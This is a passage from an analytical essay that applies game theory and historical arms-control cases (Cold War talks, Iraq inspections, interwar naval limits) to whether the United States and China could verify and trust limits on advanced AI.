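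Mutual restraint is one such result, so the theorem disproves the claim that self-interested rivals cannot cooperate without an enforcer. But it also allows many other outcomes. Two states could settle into a pattern in which both show restraint in half the periods and the same one arms alone in the rest. The exploiter would average about 4 points per period and the victim about 1.5. The victim might tolerate this because protesting would lead to both arming permanently, which would leave it with only 1 point per period. A treaty can survive for years while one side cheats and the other puts up with it, so survival alone is poor evidence that a treaty works well.

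Permanent mutual arming is also an equilibrium, however patient the states are. If each expects the other to arm in every period, neither gains by showing restraint. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the states will reach. Economists usually focus on an efficient and fairly equal one, but Slantchev calls this a justification, not part of game theory. Someone still has to propose particular terms, and each side has to believe that the other will follow them.

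Patience can delay an agreement. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then enforce it. A state that cares about the future is easier to deter from cheating, but it has more reason to hold out for the better deal because it will live with the terms for longer. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected delay in the least efficient equilibrium is one year. If they discounted the future by 5 per cent, it would be two years. Long talks may therefore be a sign that both sides expect the result to last, although a rival that only wants to waste time would behave much the same way.

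### Whether states reciprocate

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson compared ways of slowing arms races between states with different preferences. They allowed for states that misrepresent themselves, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and governments that fail to control their own forces. Each of these would weaken reciprocity. Poor intelligence lowers the chance of catching a violation, and misinterpretation produces false alarms. Forces outside their government's control can commit violations that no leader ordered, and threatening the leadership may do little to prevent them.

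Their examples are arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war. They reproduce a list of eight by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, from Britain and France in 1840–1866 to the United States and the Soviet Union after 1946. These races show that rivals can compete for decades without fighting. But the examples leave out races that led to war, so they can't show how often reciprocity succeeds. Some of the successes were also brief. Huntington dates the race between Britain and Germany to 1898–1912, and the two countries were at war by 1914.

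Downs, Rocke and Siverson also give a reason why one side's restraint may not bring restraint in return. If a state builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective, the rival might build more weapons to make up the difference, or fewer because each one now achieves less for its cost. The response depends on how sensitive the rival's demand for weapons is to price. Giving up defences could likewise lead the rival to build either fewer weapons or more. The Soviet build-up after the ABM Treaty, which Dodge counts as evidence against American assumptions, could have come from this kind of calculation as well as from a drive for superiority.

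The disarmament talks of the 1950s are a more direct test of reciprocity. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty. The talks still failed, though a believer in reciprocity might have expected the two sides to finish the treaty. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) draws on declassified American documents and concludes that the talks failed because the American government did not want an agreement at the time.

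Evangelista describes the game as Deadlock, in which a state prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. In the notation used above, P is greater than R for that state, so retaliation gives it what it already wants, and neither patience nor inspection can hold it to a limit. By his account, the sceptics' own side had these preferences in this case, though sceptics usually suspect the rival of having them. He also argues that tit-for-tat models each state as a single decision-maker and so leaves out domestic pressure to build weapons. A reciprocal offer from abroad might not have overcome that pressure.

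Fearon is more cautious about cases like this. He accepts that states sometimes share no interest in an agreement, but thinks an apparent deadlock may be hard bargaining by states holding out for better terms. A better offer or a longer wait might end a bargaining dispute, but neither would help with a government that preferred the race.

Fearon also argues that states mostly negotiate seriously where they already expect to be able to monitor and enforce the result. Studies of actual negotiations often find that governments worried less about cheating than about who would have to concede. Cheating may still be a serious problem, because the agreements that governments thought unenforceable may never have reached serious talks. Similarly, a good record of compliance with past treaties doesn't show that states would comply with a new kind of limit, because the states that kept those treaties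 had chosen limits they expected to be able to enforce.

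## Whether a rival's intentions can be learned

The threat of retaliation can deter a rival that would like to cheat. It has no effect on a rival that prefers an arms race, and it may make a frightened rival more dangerous. A government therefore has to judge what its rival wants, which it cannot observe directly. When officials call a rival untrustworthy, they are usually judging by its past conduct, and its later conduct can change that judgment.

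In the stag hunt used here, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival restrains is above two thirds. Offensive realists, theorists who think states are bound to compete for power, argue that governments can almost never be confident about each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) contrasts this view with more optimistic theories. But assuming the worst can leave a state worse off. Against a rival that is 90 per cent likely to restrain, restraint is worth 3.6 points on average and arming only 2.9. A state that arms anyway loses 0.7 points on average and also gives its rival a reason to arm.

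### How peaceable states come to arm

Two states can end up in an arms race even if each is almost sure that the other is peaceful. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models governments that differ in how readily they arm, where each knows only its own inclination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government could be facing any one of 100 possible rivals. Five would arm whatever happened. Ten more would arm if they saw a 5 per cent chance of facing an armed rival, and the first five create that chance. Now 15 will arm, so another 20 with a threshold of 15 per cent arm too. With 35 arming, the chance exceeds the one-third threshold of the 30 governments that have the stag-hunt payoffs used here. They bring the total to 65, and the last 35, whose threshold is 60 per cent, then arm as well. All 100 arm, although 95 would have preferred that nobody did.

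The fear spreads only if each group that arms frightens the next into arming. If the second group had tolerated a risk of up to 10 per cent, only the first five would have armed. Calming the most nervous of the peaceable governments can therefore prevent an arms race even if the few aggressors never change.

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talking would calm rivals in a stag hunt, since even a state that plans to arm has reason to sound peaceable. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still help if aggressors are rare. Some fairly tough governments mainly want to do whatever their rival does. They gain by speaking aggressively because this removes their doubt about how the rival will act, even though it makes the rival more likely to arm. Talk then distinguishes enough of these governments from others to bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. But the most peaceable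 and the most aggressive governments both sound conciliatory, so a listener still can't tell them apart by their words.

In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year, and Germany's hostile response at least made its position clear. In 1935 Hitler agreed to keep his navy to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. British leaders found his real strength hard to assess but thought that trusting him was worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström call his policy insincere because he signed treaties he did not intend to keep.

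### Two opposite mistakes

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's two models of how misjudging a rival can lead to war. In the spiral model, a government punishes a rival, expecting better behaviour. The rival is frightened or angry and becomes more aggressive, so the government decides the punishment was too mild and adds more. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the rival concludes that its threats worked and demands more. The rival may also ignore a later warning that is genuine, and so start a war neither side expected.

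The spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite policies, since conciliation is safer with a fearful state and firmness is safer with an aggressive one. But both kinds of rival may respond to pressure by building more weapons, so it is hard to tell them apart. A believer in the spiral model will attribute the build-up to fear, while a believer in the deterrence model will call for more pressure. Governments also tend to think that circumstances forced them to act harshly, assume that the rival knows this, and then take its reaction for unprovoked malice.

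The MIT summary lists conditions that help to choose between the models. Concessions are riskier if the rival knows it is an aggressor, because it will take them as a sign of weakness. They are also riskier if the rival is strong, if its demands are illegitimate, or if it can use what it gains to take more later. However, some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors, and firmness may provoke them as it would a fearful state.

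A government can judge the last of the risks, that gains add up, without knowing the rival's intentions. Gains from advanced chips add up because a country can use them to build AI systems that strengthen its position in the next dispute. A government unsure which model applies can, at little risk, offer concessions whose gains don't add up, such as a hotline, though it will learn little about the rival from them.

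### How large a reassuring step must be

In Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance, a state shows that it is trustworthy by making a concession that a fearful state would risk but an exploiter would refuse. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Offensive realists doubt that such concessions exist, because they expect any step to be either too dangerous for even peaceable states to take or safe enough for exploiters to copy.

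In Kydd's model, two states choose twice between restraining and arming, first over a preliminary matter and then over the main one. The payoffs below come from an experiment by Yoder and Haynes and are in thirds of a dollar. In the main round, a peaceable state gets 3 from mutual restraint, 2 from arming alone, 1 from mutual arming and 0 from restraining alone. An exploiter gets 3 from arming alone and 2 from mutual restraint, with the other payoffs unchanged. In the preliminary round, all payoffs are multiplied by *a*, the size of that round's stakes relative to the main round's. Each state initially believes that the other is peaceable with probability *t*.

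An exploiter gains *a* by arming in the preliminary round, whatever its rival does. If it shows restraint instead, it can win a peaceable rival's trust and then exploit that rival in the main round, which gives it 3 instead of 1. Since the rival is peaceable with probability *t*, this deception gains the exploiter 2*t* on average. The exploiter will not imitate a peaceable state if *a* is at least 2*t*.

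A peaceable state that restrains first gains *a* + 2 if its rival is also peaceable, because it does better in the preliminary round and the two then cooperate on the main matter. If the rival is an exploiter, it loses *a*. It will restrain first if *t*(*a* + 2) is at least (1 − *t*)*a*. When *t* is below one half, this requires *a* to be at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Initial chance that the rival is peaceable | Smallest step an exploiter would not imitate | Largest step a peaceable state would risk |
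|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of the main stakes | 25% of the main stakes |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 150% |

With these payoffs, some first step always works, and Kydd argued that peaceable states could reassure each other however deep their initial mistrust. But if the initial chance that a rival is peaceable is 10 per cent, the range of steps that work is so narrow that a government could easily miss it. The result also depends on Kydd's assumption that both kinds of state lose equally when a rival exploits their restraint. In the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a peaceable state loses 2 points when this happens, while an exploitative state loses only 1. With those payoffs, no first step separates the two kinds of state unless the initial chance that the rival is peaceable is at least 43 per cent.

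Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates at an American university. A computer paired them at random, assigned each player to be peaceable or exploitative, and told them the odds that their partner was peaceable. The results supported Kydd's mechanism. When the first step was worth a fifth of the main stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative moves came from peaceable players. When it was worth twice the main stakes, nearly 85 per cent did, but fewer players cooperated. Peaceable pairs did best when the first step was medium-sized.

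Reassurance worked less well than the theory predicts, however. When players began with a one-in-three chance of facing a peaceable partner, peaceable pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even with medium-sized steps. Students playing for small sums differ from governments, but they had the advantage of knowing the payoffs and the odds, which governments do not. The experiment suggests that intentions can be learned in part, and that deep mistrust makes learning them harder than Kydd thought.

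### Osgood's strategy and the Cold War

In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to begin, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to respond, but does not require it to. The rival must be able to check each step, and the state keeps enough weapons to retaliate. The state continues making concessions for a while even if the rival does not respond, makes larger ones if the rival reciprocates, and responds in proportion if the rival takes advantage. Tit-for-tat cannot end an arms race that has already begun, because each side keeps copying the other, but GRIT gives one side a reason to stop first. Its weakness, by Kydd's reasoning, is that a very safe first step reveals little about the state's intentions.

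Supporters often cite President Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Waging Nonviolence (2013) counts the speech and the moratorium among the steps that produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August. Kennedy took some risk, because Khrushchev had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever (Hoover Institution). But Kennedy could resume testing at any time, and the treaty still allowed both countries to test underground.

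There are other explanations for the treaty. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes it to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis and to Khrushchev's political desperation, since he needed relief from the cost of the arms race. McGuire also credits the crisis. The crisis and Kennedy's gesture could both have mattered, because leaders who had been frightened into wanting a treaty might still have needed evidence that the other side wanted one too. We can't tell from the sequence of events how much the gesture added. The thaw also stalled by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it as a test of such gestures, attributed this partly to West German objections and an approaching American election.

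Mikhail Gorbachev made much larger concessions. In December 1988 he announced cuts in Soviet troops, and he accepted the main Western proposals in talks on conventional forces in Europe. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, defends his earlier argument that these initiatives resembled GRIT, perhaps unintentionally. Kydd has argued that Gorbachev changed American minds only when he made sacrifices such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. An expansionist government would have been very reluctant to give up eastern Europe and would have found it hard to take back.

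Many conservatives instead credit American strength with ending the Cold War, a view that Ralph (1999), in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War*, contrasts with Collins's. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the contest, its troop cuts are weaker evidence of its intentions, because an aggressive government short of money might have made them too. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, gives weight to both the leaders and economic and social change. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be explained as a process of developing trust, while Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, objects that a focus on Gorbachev's policies is too narrow. The end of the Cold War is good evidence that large concessions can change a rival's beliefs, but weaker evidence that a series of small, cautious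 ones would have done so.

Washington was also slow to reciprocate. According to Collins, the Reagan administration accepted the concessions and credited its own toughness for them. Ralph thought American officials doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry out his aims more than the aims themselves. No concession could fully remove that doubt, because a successor might have reversed his policies. Collins adds that Russians later felt betrayed, which helped extreme politicians and pushed moderates to delay ratifying START II, a further treaty on nuclear cuts.

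### What Chinese statements on AI reveal

Chinese officials have talked about the dangers of AI for years. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements up to July 2026. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

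The collection includes warnings from scientists as well as diplomats. Andrew Yao, who helps lead the AI safety institute that China founded in 2025, has warned of "existential risks" from models intelligent enough to deceive people. His colleague Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

MIRI chose statements that it found promising, so the collection cannot show how typical they are. Apart from Xi's agreement with Biden about nuclear weapons, none of the official statements names a limit that China would accept on its own AI. These statements are also consistent with Dodge and Hochberg's belief that Beijing wants limits only so that it can cheat on them. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Xi's remark that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Such appeals for sharing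 the technology would also suit a country trying to catch up.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little such statements should change an estimate. Suppose an American official thinks China is 60 per cent likely to be peaceable. If a peaceable China would make these statements 95 per cent of the time and an exploitative China 90 per cent of the time, hearing them should raise the estimate only to 61 per cent. The statements fit both readings almost equally well, so they do not support the tactical reading either.

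Evidence about what China is building might reveal more. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports a Chinese expert's view that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was not driving Communist Party policy, and that Chinese companies were generally more interested in robots and other products with immediate uses. If he is right, China would have less reason to cheat on a limit aimed at the most advanced systems. But this was one unnamed expert speaking at a conference in late 2025, and he acknowledged that the largest Chinese companies were also pursuing AGI.

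### Which acts would be costly

Yoder and Haynes list several signals of peaceful intent that theorists of reassurance think an aggressive state would be reluctant to send. A state can cut its military spending, pass up an easy chance to expand, invest in defensive technology, or join institutions that constrain it. It can also commit publicly to peaceful aims that its citizens would punish it for abandoning, though this works better in countries where citizens can remove their leaders.

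China would give up little by calling for a global ceiling on AI, because a ceiling favours the country that is behind. It would give up more by agreeing that both countries should slow down by the same proportion, especially with inspections good enough to catch cheating. Opening its best models to independent tests before the United States did the same would also put it at a disadvantage, because the tests would expose the models' weaknesses. Giving models away is weaker evidence of its intentions, because free models win users and influence abroad.

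Suppose that a peaceable China would accept such tests 60 per cent of the time and an exploitative one 15 per cent. Acceptance would then raise the official's estimate of the chance that China is peaceable from 60 to 86 per cent, and refusal would lower it to 41. A peaceable China might also refuse for fear that the testers were spies, so refusal would not prove bad intentions. Nor would acceptance rule out a race, even if China were peaceable, because it might still race out of fear.

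If mistrust is deep, both governments may have to start with a smaller step. One country could promptly report a serious accident involving its own AI, even if nobody else would have found out. Reporting it would put the country at some disadvantage but would not endanger its security. Several such reports over a few years might show, as a single one could not, that the government keeps its promises even when doing so is somewhat to its disadvantage.

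The United States could also signal its intentions. Supplying China with more advanced chips would send a signal because it would set back an American government bent on dominance, but it would be dangerous, since China could keep the benefit if it turned out to be hostile. Letting independent experts test American models would be safer, as would publishing the conditions for relaxing a particular export control and then keeping to them. The promise alone would be easy to make, so Chinese officials would learn more from seeing Washington relax the control when China had met the conditions.

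### Why Beijing mistrusts Washington

Chinese officials have to make the same estimate about the United States. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, describes how they see it in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that American documents about "winning the AI race" turned a technical matter into one of national power, and that many in China believe the United States talks about security in order to contain Chinese development. Kulacki traces American restrictions on technology back to the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989.

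In a second essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao lists newer grievances. After a Chinese company released a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, people in Washington accused Chinese firms of copying American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington did not follow this advice in November.

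American officials would answer that they are responding to smuggling and copying. Each side may sincerely see its own measures as defensive, as Jervis's account of spirals predicts. Other American conduct, including withdrawals from treaties, also gives Beijing grounds for doubt. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran. Chinese officials who study the Cold War might also conclude from Gorbachev's experience that Washington would take their concessions as proof that pressure works.

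Xiao adds that Chinese diplomats tend to regard trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western governments expect rules and transparency to build it. Beijing could therefore see an American offer of mutual inspections as a demand to expose itself before any trust exists. Her colleague Dong disagrees that trust must come first, and Xiao herself recommends limited technical cooperation that does not depend on it. But she conceded in September that Beijing had not publicly stated clear aims for the new dialogue, which leaves American officials with little to test.

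Warm relations between the two presidents are of limited help in judging a rival's intentions. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even if Xi believed him, he would have learned little about the intentions of the president who takes office in January 2029.

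## Whether cheating can be detected without exposing too much

A government that can't learn what its rival wants may still be able to find out what the rival is building. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would soon discover cheating, and the rival's intentions would matter much less. Inspectors also cost very little compared with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom accept enough inspection to make limits work because monitoring good enough to prove a state's compliance may also show its rival how to defeat that state. They call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it can prevent an agreement that both sides want.

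### One state that may arm and one that watches

In the model, state A watches state B, which may try to arm. The two states are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 point per period. If each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, the present and all future periods are together worth 20 points.

At the start of each period, A either offers B a share of what is in dispute or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. A costly action ends the game, and each side gets what it expects from the conflict. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept. If B rejects the offer, conflict also follows. If B accepts, it can secretly pay for an attempt to arm. A learns at once if the attempt succeeds. If it fails, A may detect it, and B can try again in the next period.

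Without an agreement, B keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, while A either puts up with this or starts a conflict. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* points out that B keeps inspectors out because they would learn things that help A in a conflict. Hiding the programme isn't the reason, since A already assumes that B is arming. An agreement can spare both sides the losses from arming and conflict. A gives B a better share than B could otherwise expect in return for not arming, and withdraws the reward if it catches B trying to arm.

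The symbols below simplify Coe and Vaynman's notation, and the numbers are invented. All values are totals over present and future periods.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
| *k* | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that fails | To be found |
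| *n* | Value to B of being newly armed | 16 |
| *a* | Value to A of having no deal | 11 |
| *b* | Value to B of having no deal | 8 |
| *S* | What a deal saves: 1/(1 − δ) − *a* − *b* | 1 |
| *w* | Value to A of a conflict that begins while B is open to inspectors | 11 or more |
| *v* | Value to B of the same conflict | 8 or less |

With these numbers, A would start a conflict immediately if there were no deal, and the conflict would destroy 1 of the 20 points.

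### How much outside monitoring has to catch

Some agreements need no inspectors because satellites, spies and intercepted messages are good enough. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 shows that such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*n* − *b*) − *k*.

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain from one attempt to arm, compared with having no deal, minus the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the most that A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if the attempt succeeds (λ) or if it fails and A detects it (τ(1 − λ)).

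In the example, the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2, or 0.56. The left-hand side is 0.095 + 0.855τ, so A has to detect at least 54 per cent of failed attempts in each period. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different requirements.

| Change to the example | Detection needed in each period |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Being newly armed is worth 18 to B | 77% |
| Conflict destroys 3 points (*a* = 10, *b* = 7) | 14% |
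| A can arm too, at the same cost and odds, and success is worth 16 to it | 87% on each side |

An agreement needs much less monitoring if both sides would suffer badly without it, because a cheater then has more to lose. It needs more monitoring if both sides can arm, because the same saving has to deter two potential cheaters. The 87 per cent comes from an extension of the model in the appendix.

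The terms of a limit also affect how closely a state has to watch its rival. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one secret weapon matters more when there are supposed to be none. A rival skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching because it is more likely to succeed quickly if it tries to cheat. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because they are large and don't look like anything civilian.

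### What inspectors may learn

If outside monitoring catches too little, B can admit inspectors. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for a deal of this kind. One is the inequality above, with τ now standing for the higher rate of detection that inspectors make possible. If A would gain more from a conflict while B is open than from having no deal, *w* and *v* take the place of *a* and *b*, including in *S*. The other condition concerns B's security:

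1 + δ*w* − *k* + δ[λ*n* + (1 − λ)*b*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The 20 points must be enough for A to prefer the deal to attacking with what the inspectors have learned, and for B to prefer it to expelling the inspectors and openly trying to arm. In the example, this requires 9.16 + 0.95*w* ≤ 20, so *w*, the value of conflict to A after inspections, can be no more than about 11.4. Without inspectors, conflict was worth 11 to A, so the deal fails if inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict by 4 per cent or more.

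Suppose satellites alone catch 40 per cent of failed attempts, and each further 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.1 points of conflict value from B to A. Inspections that raise detection to 60 per cent then bring *w* to 11.2. At that level the deal needs 57 per cent detection, so it holds. But if each 10 percentage points shifts 0.3 points, the same inspections bring *w* to 11.6, which is too dangerous for B. Any inspections limited enough to be safe for B would catch too little, so no deal is possible. B may be willing to comply, but the deal still fails because A can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

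The trade-off is mild when inspectors can check a limit without visiting places that hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear weapons material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Bomb-making is quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. This difference helps explain why the Iran deal included extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases might have given the United States a list of targets. Critics who wanted perfect transparency may have been asking for a deal that Iran could not safely accept.

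### Why a strong temptation may not prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain by arming and even if detection is imperfect. With enough monitoring, they write, "there is no need for trust", and it doesn't matter whether either side is revisionist. They reason that a fully monitored deal gives B no head start. If B cheats, A knows immediately and can respond as quickly as it could have without a deal. In the meantime, both sides save the cost of an arms race.

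This seems to contradict the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which no inspector can deter a rival that gains enough from cheating for one period without a response. The two models differ in how much a cheater can achieve before anyone responds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater always gets the full advantage for one period. Coe and Vaynman assume periods so short that one attempt to arm costs very little and hardly ever succeeds (their proof treats *k* and λ as "arbitrarily small"). In the example, if one attempt had more than about a 15 per cent chance of success, the deal would fail even with perfect detection.

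The result therefore covers capabilities that take much longer to build than the other side takes to respond, which excludes breakout, where a state completes a forbidden capability before others can act. The claim that A loses nothing by agreeing is also weaker if A would otherwise have struck before B began to arm, because a deal requires A to wait for a violation.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman think a modest number of them would make deals harder to sustain but would not change the results qualitatively.

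### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Resolution 687 linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament and put the burden of proof on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded and found no such weapons.

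Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme but were also where Saddam lived. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

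High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. The officials had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They found little direct evidence, but they expected to find little because Iraq was good at hiding things. Iraq would have kept inspectors away from the Special Security Office whether or not it had weapons, so the obstruction should have changed their estimate very little.

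Coe and Vaynman say that no evidence supports the widely believed alternative explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, and that much evidence contradicts it. Saddam and his advisers also came to doubt that any amount of compliance would end the sanctions. That would have made them less cooperative in general, but it doesn't explain why the visits they obstructed were mostly to palaces and security offices.

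Coe and Vaynman go further and claim there would have been no war without the trade-off. The claim depends on their view that American policy aimed mainly at Iraq's weapons. If Washington also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, as its support for his opponents suggests, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each could be monitored from outside. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the Admiralty was confident it would spot large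 ones.

Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. Conscription let a state expand its army quickly, and factories that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on both, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany under the Versailles Treaty. Even the French, who wanted strict controls on Germany, admitted that this supervision had worked.

Britain refused inspection at home to hide its military weakness. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty considered them tolerable only if other countries did not know. British ministers worried particularly about France, which relied on Britain's promise under the Locarno Treaty to help defend it against Germany. If French inspectors saw how little Britain had, the promise would lose its value. The United States similarly feared what Japan would learn about American defences in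 the Philippines.

The naval case supports the theory well, because the Admiralty said in private what the model predicts. The British case fits the theory less well. In the model, B fears that the monitor will attack or arm against it, but Britain mostly feared that a friendly country would stop relying on Britain. Openness still posed a security risk, and the case shows that a state may have reasons to keep out inspectors who pose no military threat.

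Coe and Vaynman searched conference transcripts and British and American internal papers for evidence that the powers limited warships because they thought them more offensive than other weapons, and found little. Governments could not agree on which arms were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

### Espionage and inspection in the Cold War

According to a declassified history from the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with Moscow from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

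The Soviet complaint had some basis. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* gives the example of President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal. Eisenhower wanted each superpower to let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, which might have calmed fears of a surprise attack. But the United States already had enough weapons to attack the Soviet nuclear forces, and mainly lacked accurate information about where they were, which the flights would have supplied. In 1959 the Soviet Union did accept inspections in Antarctica, where they put none of its military secrets at risk.

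American officials recognised the same problem from their own side. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, noted that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but bring a greater "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Forty years later, after the discovery of a huge Soviet biological weapons programme, the United States opposed inspections that could have checked whether the programme had ended. It did so mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

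Coe and Vaynman compare two sets of talks to see what happened when outside monitoring improved. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 relied on satellites instead. Satellites could count silos and submarines more reliably than the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. The Heritage Foundation, a critic of these agreements, wrote that advances in satellite monitoring had made possible limits that would once have been unthinkable, although it thought that Washington had also relaxed its standards.

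Between 1964 and 1972 the view from space improved, but the Soviet Union also caught up with the United States in missiles. A freeze in 1964 would have locked it into having fewer weapons, as the appendix acknowledges in a footnote. American satellites had also been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so the theory depends on a gradual improvement in their coverage, which is harder to date than a first launch. The comparison is a better explanation of why SALT I limited silos than of why the two sides reached agreement at all.

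The INF talks are a better test of inspections, because satellites could not reliably follow small missiles on mobile launchers. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Soviet officials feared the inspections would expose weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops", because it could have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to inspection. They came to dislike it because it would also have let Soviet inspectors into factories working on stealth aircraft and radar.

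In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators found a way to check compliance that revealed less. A Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, as well as the banned SS-20. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. The Americans developed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart without anyone opening the canisters. Moscow later accused the inspectors of collecting images a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

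The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about what inspectors would see. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeev, warned the Politburo that inspections in Europe would reveal that Soviet divisions there were weak and disorganised. The political leaders overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide inadequacies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the leaders decided that openness would embarrass the armed forces without changing the balance of power.

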